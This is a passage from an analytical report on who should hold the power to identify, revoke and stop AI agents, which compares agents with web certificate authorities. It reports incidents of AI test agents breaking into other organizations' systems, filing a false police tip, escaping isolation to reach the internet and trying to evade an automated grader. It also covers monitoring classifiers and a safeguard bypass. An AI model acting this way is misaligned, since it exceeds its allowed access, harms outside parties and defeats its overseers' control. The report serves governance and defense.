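Much of the delay in Philadelphia probably arose because Anthropic finds such cases by searching an enormous number of stored transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't find a fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

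Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The false tip would have been easy to overlook in a search for break-ins because Anthropic had sent the model to real web pages, and filling out a form is a normal step in many web tasks.

### What the police could not do for themselves

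The site's spam handling prevented the worst result, detectives spending time on a false lead. The police could also have blocked a network address or added a test to keep out bots, but they had no reason to because they did not know an AI had written the tip. They could not have found out which company ran the agent, whether it had sent other tips, or whether it was still running. Only Anthropic had the transcript linking the tip to its model.

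Signed requests would have helped only if Anthropic had used them. The police could then have identified the sender as soon as they looked at the tip. But a tip line has to accept people who want to remain anonymous, so the police could hardly reject every unsigned visitor. An agent that does not sign its requests can pass as one of those people.

### How a developer stops an agent

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This cut its test agents off from the police site and every other site, including those whose operators had never heard of Anthropic and could not have asked for protection. As a result, Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on real websites. The suspension did not affect customers who run their own agents on Claude. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

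The company also has a faster, narrower control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that monitors a model's actions during tests. If the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can therefore shut the model down before any outsider is affected. It probably would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip, because the model's internet access in that test was expected.

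In both cases Anthropic was running its own agent, so it was both the deployer and the model developer. It has less control when a customer runs the agent. It can stop serving the model to that customer, but first it has to work out which customer is responsible. A site that complained could supply the time and text of a request, and Anthropic could look for a match in its records. If the customer reached Claude through another company's cloud service, Anthropic might have no transcript to search. A developer that lets people download its model can't cut them off, because they can run it on their own computers.

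Forkast reports that a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to suspend or slow down their models. The requirement would preserve a way to stop an agent, but the Philadelphia police still would not have known whom to ask.

### Speed, evidence and appeal

| Case | What the company withdrew or tried to withdraw | How fast | On what evidence | With what appeal |
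|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare and Perplexity | Reputation, and access to sites that use its blocking rules | By the day it published its findings | Test sites and its own traffic analysis | None outside Cloudflare |
| Amazon and Comet | Access, through a court order | Four months from lawsuit to order, which never took effect | Evidence that both sides could contest in court | Ninth Circuit, which ruled for Perplexity |
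| Amazon and Muse | Access, through a technical block | Soon after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse | Amazon's own observations | None built in, though Meta can negotiate or sue |
| Anthropic and its test agents | Operation on the live internet | Within 83 days of the false tip | Its own transcripts | Not needed, since Anthropic restricted itself |

The lawsuit was the only attempt that gave the agent's maker a hearing before an independent judge, and the only one that failed. Amazon had to show harm and explain which law Perplexity had broken. It did not have to do either before it blocked Muse, and neither did Cloudflare before it removed Perplexity from its list. Perplexity got a full appeal over access to one store, but none over the Cloudflare listing, which affected its access to a large part of the web.

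## Who should hold which power over agents

Browser makers, a network company, a model developer and several judges have all used or limited the power to refuse an issuer, cancel a credential, block a visitor or stop software from running. A company that lets another company's AI agent place orders may need any of these remedies, but no single organization should control them all.

### Two stops in the summer of 2026

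*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes two recent stops that did not involve credentials. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a program to block the bypass. A company whose agents ran on Fable could have lost the model for almost three weeks, even if its agents had done nothing wrong.

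In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents they were. Four days later, OpenAI traced them to its own test. So a victim can defend its systems against an unidentified agent, but it doesn't know whom to ask to shut the agent down.

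### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Evidence | Who decided | Speed | Whom the remedy hurt | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Forged Google certificate | The certificate and a break-in with unreliable logs | Each browser maker | Days after the public warning | Dutch agencies and other customers | None |
| WoSign, 2016 | False dates and a hidden purchase | Log timestamps and company registers | Browser makers | About two months to the cut-off | Customers, at renewal | None |
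| Symantec, 2017 | Partners' careless checks | Certificates and audit reports | Browser makers | About 21 months to full distrust | Website owners | None, though Google negotiated |
| DarkMatter, 2019 | Reports of hacking | Journalism | Mozilla | Months | DarkMatter and its customers | None |
| Kazakhstan, 2019 | State interception | Forged certificates | Browser makers | Five weeks | Hardly anyone, since interception had paused | None |
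| TrustCor, 2022 | Ties to a surveillance business | Company records and a test app | Each browser maker | About three weeks at Mozilla | Customers, some retroactively | None |
| DigiCert, 2024 | Faulty domain check | DigiCert's own records | DigiCert under common rules, and a judge | Five days instead of one | Customers and their users | Federal court, for one customer |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated late revocation | Public incident reports | Browser makers | Months | Customers, who had to change CA | None |
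| eMudhra, 2026 | Eight guessable keys | Keys that anyone could recalculate | Each software maker | Same day in two browsers, weeks elsewhere | Few people for the key block, many website owners for the root removal | None |
| Perplexity's crawler, 2025 | Disguised visits | Cloudflare's tests and traffic analysis | Cloudflare | By the day it published its findings | Perplexity and its users | None |
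| Amazon and Comet, 2025–26 | Undisclosed shopping agent | Evidence in court | Judges | Four months to an order that never took effect | Nobody, because the order never took effect | Appeals court |
| False police tip, 2026 | A form that a test agent submitted | Anthropic's transcripts | Anthropic | Within 83 days | Anthropic's own research | Not needed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Break-in by test agents | Hugging Face's monitoring | Hugging Face | Before it knew the source | Nobody outside OpenAI's test | Not needed |
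| Fable 5, 2026 | A way around safeguards | No specific security finding made public | US Commerce Department | Three days after release | Everyone who used the models | No set procedure |

Quick decisions were easier to accept when outsiders could check the evidence. Anyone could recalculate eMudhra's keys, so browser makers did not have to argue about whether the danger was real. Cloudflare and the Commerce Department also acted fast, but outsiders could not examine all their evidence, and the companies they cut off disputed that evidence.

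Courts provided the only outside appeals. Alegeus got a court order against DigiCert within about an hour, while Perplexity won on appeal nine months after Amazon sued it. An agent can do a lot of damage in nine months, so an appeal should usually come after an emergency block, as long as the block is narrow enough for an innocent company to survive it.

The remedies mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Website owners had to replace certificates because of their CA's mistakes, and companies lost Fable because of a bypass they had not used. Blocking eMudhra's eight keys did far less harm than removing its root. Remedies for agents should likewise do less harm if somebody can act against one agent without acting against its issuer or model.

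### Six separate powers

| Power | What it means for a purchasing agent | Who mainly holds it on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Choosing the identifier that refers to the agent | The website's owner, by choosing a domain |
| Vouching | Confirming that the agent belongs to the manufacturer | The CA |
| Setting rules for issuers | Deciding what issuers must check and how soon they must revoke | The CA/Browser Forum and root programs |
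| Distrusting an issuer | Refusing all the agents it vouches for | Root programs |
| Revoking a credential | Canceling this agent's credential | The CA, with browser blocklists as a backup |
| Stopping | Halting the agent and dealing with its unfinished work | The website's owner or hosting company |

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The same questions are useful for the other five powers. For example, a steel supplier can often tell that an agent has ordered too much steel, but it usually can't tell whether the agent's issuer checks its customers properly.

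### Where the comparison with websites fails

A few browser makers can protect most people who visit websites. Agents have no equivalent, because every supplier that admits them is a relying party. Many suppliers are small and have nobody who could judge an issuer. A shared list of trusted issuers would help, but each supplier would have to choose a list and, as the eMudhra case showed, keep its copy up to date.

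Verifying identity also resolves fewer concerns for an agent than for a website. Someone visiting a bank's website mainly wants to know that it belongs to the bank, but a supplier also has to worry about what a genuine agent will do. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that uses an existing company account with broad permissions. The agent buys items outside company policy, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details, and auditors notice two weeks later. Every action came from a valid account, so someone would have had to monitor the agent's behavior to know to revoke the account on the first day.

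Many correctly identified agents can also share one flaw. Reid and colleagues point out that a company may run many copies of an agent from a single specification, all with the same flaw. A supplier that blocks one copy of a manufacturer's agent may meet another a second later, so it needs to be able to refuse every copy of that agent without refusing everything else the manufacturer runs.

Distrusting a website's certificate doesn't stop the website, and its owner can install a new certificate. But an agent that is stopped may have already paid for goods without arranging their delivery. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but it does not define that state. A steel-buying agent would probably not count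 as high-risk under the Act, so its owner and suppliers need to define a safe state in their contracts.

Some agents may also resist being stopped. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case tried to evade their automated grader. The stop control should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal control of agents, mentions Sentry, an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors an agent from outside the computer system it runs on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. That would help against a break-in, but not against an agent that orders too much steel through an approved connection, because that agent hasn't left its boundary.

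Conflicts of interest could also be worse than on the web. Google runs a root program and a CA, and it also develops AI models. If it also kept the main list of issuers for agents, it could exclude a rival's issuer and shut out the rival's agents at the same time. It might have a sound security reason, but outsiders would need to see the evidence. The organization that keeps the list should not decide alone whether to exclude a competitor.

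### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents. In an open environment, there is no common authority, and a company should by default distrust the agents it meets.

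In the singular tier, one organization can hold all six powers because it also bears most of the consequences. In the federated tier, the members can use a contract to divide the powers and decide who is on call at night. An open environment has only what its participants build voluntarily, such as public standards and services that check identities, so a supplier there should assume that nobody will stop a bad agent on its behalf.

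The tiers are a good guide to who can act, but one agent may work in all three. A purchasing agent might ask its own company's stock agent how much steel is left, order from a supplier under contract, and request a price from a seller it found online. It could safely have broad permissions in the first conversation but should have almost none in the last. A company should therefore set permissions for each relationship, not once for the whole agent.

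Reid and colleagues also asked companies what agents they were running in mid-2026. Most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits, and companies rarely connected agents on purpose. Most companies therefore still have time to agree on who should hold these powers before they need to use them.

### Naming agents without tracking people

The deployer is the best candidate to name an agent, since it knows which agents it runs and can be held responsible for what they do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view in *Back to the Future*, which recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also warns against letting agents borrow a person's login, because nobody can then tell who did what.

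NIST favors short-lived credentials and narrow permissions for agents. A proposal from SpruceID, which sells identity software, fits this approach. It would give an agent a lasting identity tied to its owner, but let its permissions expire with each task. A chain of delegation would lead back to a legally responsible person. The lasting identity lets a supplier recognize an agent that caused trouble last month, and the short-lived permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential.

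A deployer might rename a misbehaving agent to escape its record. A government register would make that harder. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) likens the proposed system to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies and that his office planned to start testing tools in fall 2026.

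A central register suits government agencies' own agents, because the government deploys them and needs to know what is running on its networks. It would work less well for commerce, where some agents exist for only a few minutes and a company may create thousands of copies in a day. Registering the company responsible for them would be easier. A central register of agents would also give the government a record of what many people and companies were doing.

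The main privacy objection to identifying agents is that companies could recognize the same agent in different places and piece together its user's health, finances and plans. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction would reveal much more than a list of visited websites.

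Flanagan accepts that identification can help settle who pays when an agent exceeds its budget or buys the wrong thing. But a shop may also want to identify agents because they skip its advertisements. What must be disclosed should therefore depend on why it is needed. A manufacturer that orders steel should disclose its legal identity, since the supplier may have to sue it. A person's shopping agent should normally have to prove only that it is authorized to spend the money, and it could use a different identifier at each shop. An issuer could keep the link to the person and disclose it only in a serious dispute, although the issuer would then hold sensitive records.

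### Vouching for a company, not for good behavior

Companies that already trade with each other can vouch for their own agents in a peer federation, without relying on an outside issuer. But a supplier has little reason to trust a manufacturer it has never heard of, so it needs an independent issuer to confirm which legal entity is behind the manufacturer's agent.

Several organizations want to fill this gap. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, reports that the login standards group FIDO, the identity company iProov and GLEIF are working on trust and human approval for agents. Their experience checking people and companies is useful. But an industry body's members often sell the checks it recommends, so suppliers should have a say in which checks are worth paying for.

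A model developer could confirm which of its models an agent uses and which safeguards are on. Often only the developer can see this, because the model runs on its own computers. But the developer earns money from the agent's use, and it doesn't know whether a manufacturer using the agent wanted twenty tons of steel. The developer's statement should cover only the model, and others should confirm the company's identity and the agent's authority.

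An issuer should likewise promise only what it can check, such as that the agent belongs to the manufacturer.

### Setting the rules and removing bad issuers

An industry body is a good place to write common rules for issuers, because issuers and relying parties can both point out what won't work. The CA/Browser Forum has done this successfully for certificates, but the customers who had to replace certificates in a hurry had no vote. A body for agents should give votes to deployers and suppliers, including small ones, and no company should be able to pass a rule alone.

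A government could write the rules instead, and it would answer to voters and courts. But a rule that requires companies to accept approved issuers could keep a dangerous issuer in use, as people feared with the EU's rules on website certificates. Governments should be able to punish fraud and abuse of market power, but not to force a supplier to admit an agent.

The supplier should have the final say on which issuers to distrust, since it bears the loss if an issuer is careless. Most suppliers don't have time to read audits, but a large platform could do it for them and push an emergency block to every customer within minutes. However, a platform has conflicts of interest, which are the best reason not to let one do this for everybody.

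Several independent organizations could instead publish lists of acceptable issuers, and suppliers could choose among them and override individual entries. This would cost more than a single list, and the lists would sometimes disagree. A supplier could then accept a disputed issuer for price inquiries but refuse it for large orders. Each list would also need to rest on its own investigations, because otherwise one mistaken report could affect them all.

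A list keeper should be able to block an issuer immediately if someone has stolen the issuer's key. For less urgent problems, such as missed deadlines, the issuer should get the same notice, chance to reply and independent review that a root program owes a CA.

### Revoking a credential and stopping the agent

The deployer should always be able to revoke its agent's credential, and the issuer should be able to revoke it if the issuer made a mistake or someone has stolen the key. A supplier needs no permission to refuse an agent on its own server. But a supplier's complaint alone should not get the credential revoked everywhere, because a competitor or a supplier in a billing dispute could misuse that power. A complaint should instead oblige the deployer to respond quickly.

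A revocation should also determine what happens to orders the agent has already placed. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares ending an agent's authority to dismissing a human agent at common law. It proposes a legal document that ends the authority whether or not the agent cooperates and settles the status of acts before and after it ends. Such documents can also fix damages in advance. This is a useful addition to technical revocation, but the supplier must be notified. A supplier that ships steel in good faith before the notice arrives should still get paid.

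The deployer should normally stop the agent, because it can see what the agent was doing across all its suppliers. But the deployer may be unavailable, hacked or dishonest. The cloud host and the model developer are sensible backups, since they can stop the agent without the deployer's cooperation. They know much less about the unfinished work, so they should act only on evidence of serious, ongoing harm, and should limit the stop to one deployment where they can. A stop becomes much broader when a developer cannot separate its users, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows.

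Perez wants the law to require a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent, and to let public authorities order emergency stops at the companies that supply the infrastructure. A government has the best claim to this power when an agent threatens people who have no contract with anyone involved. The order against Anthropic is the best objection to giving governments this power. The government disclosed no specific national security finding and had no procedure setting out when the models could return. An emergency power should come with a short time limit, written reasons and quick court review.

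Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody had stopped the system. For harms such as fraud, somebody usually had the means to intervene but lacked clear authority, whereas for agents the means were mostly missing. The database is not a random sample of AI failures, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. But the difference between the two groups suggests that new laws will achieve little for agents unless companies also build ways to stop them.

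Someone also has to be responsible for stopping agents. Perez describes a man caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though they all had the authority to press it, and he later died. A company that runs agents overnight should name the person on call and let that person stop the agents without asking a manager.

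Asking a person to approve every action works poorly. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It is better to let software enforce the ordinary limits and ask a person to approve only unusual orders.

### A purchasing agent on a Saturday night

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent normally buys 20 tons of steel a week from one supplier. One Saturday night it starts placing that order every 30 seconds. Its credential is valid, and each order is within the limit for a single purchase. In an hour it would place about 120 orders totaling 2,400 tons, more than two years' supply. Even a credential that expired after five minutes would let through about ten orders.

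In the first minute, only software is likely to detect the problem. The supplier's server should limit the daily total as well as each order. If the daily limit is 40 tons, the server accepts two orders and holds the third. It should then refuse new orders from every copy of the agent but still let the agent check and cancel existing ones. It should also signal the warehouse system to delay loading. The manufacturer's software could enforce the same limit and pause the agent. The issuer, the model developer and the government can't act yet because they don't know there is a problem.

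In the first hour, the supplier's night staff call the emergency number in the contract and send the manufacturer the times and contents of the orders. The manufacturer's on-call engineer pauses purchases, saves a list of everything the agent has started, and then shuts the agent down. Shutting it down before saving the list might leave the engineer guessing what it had ordered elsewhere. The engineer also revokes the agent's credential and any others it obtained, and warns other suppliers.

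If nobody answers, the supplier can keep the agent out. That contains its own loss, so it has no good reason to ask the model developer for a shutdown. But if twenty suppliers report the same thing and some have already shipped steel, the cloud host or the developer should suspend that deployment and keep the manufacturer's other agents running. The issuer should suspend the credential if there are signs of a stolen key. It identified the agent correctly, so nobody has a reason to distrust the issuer.

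**In the first week**, the two companies compare records. They may find that the supplier's server accepted the first order but sent back an error message, so the agent kept resending it. The supplier would then share the blame, which is a good reason why its complaint alone should not have been enough to revoke the agent's credential everywhere. If someone had changed the agent's instructions, the manufacturer would have to find out how. If a model update had caused the repetition, the developer should warn its other customers. The keepers of issuer lists would have reason to investigate only if the issuer had given the credential to an impostor.

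The manufacturer can restart the agent with a new credential, a lower daily limit and a person to approve the first few orders. If the companies can't agree on who pays for the second 20 tons, an arbitrator or a court can decide. While they wait, the supplier doesn't have to readmit the agent, and the manufacturer can order its steel by phone.
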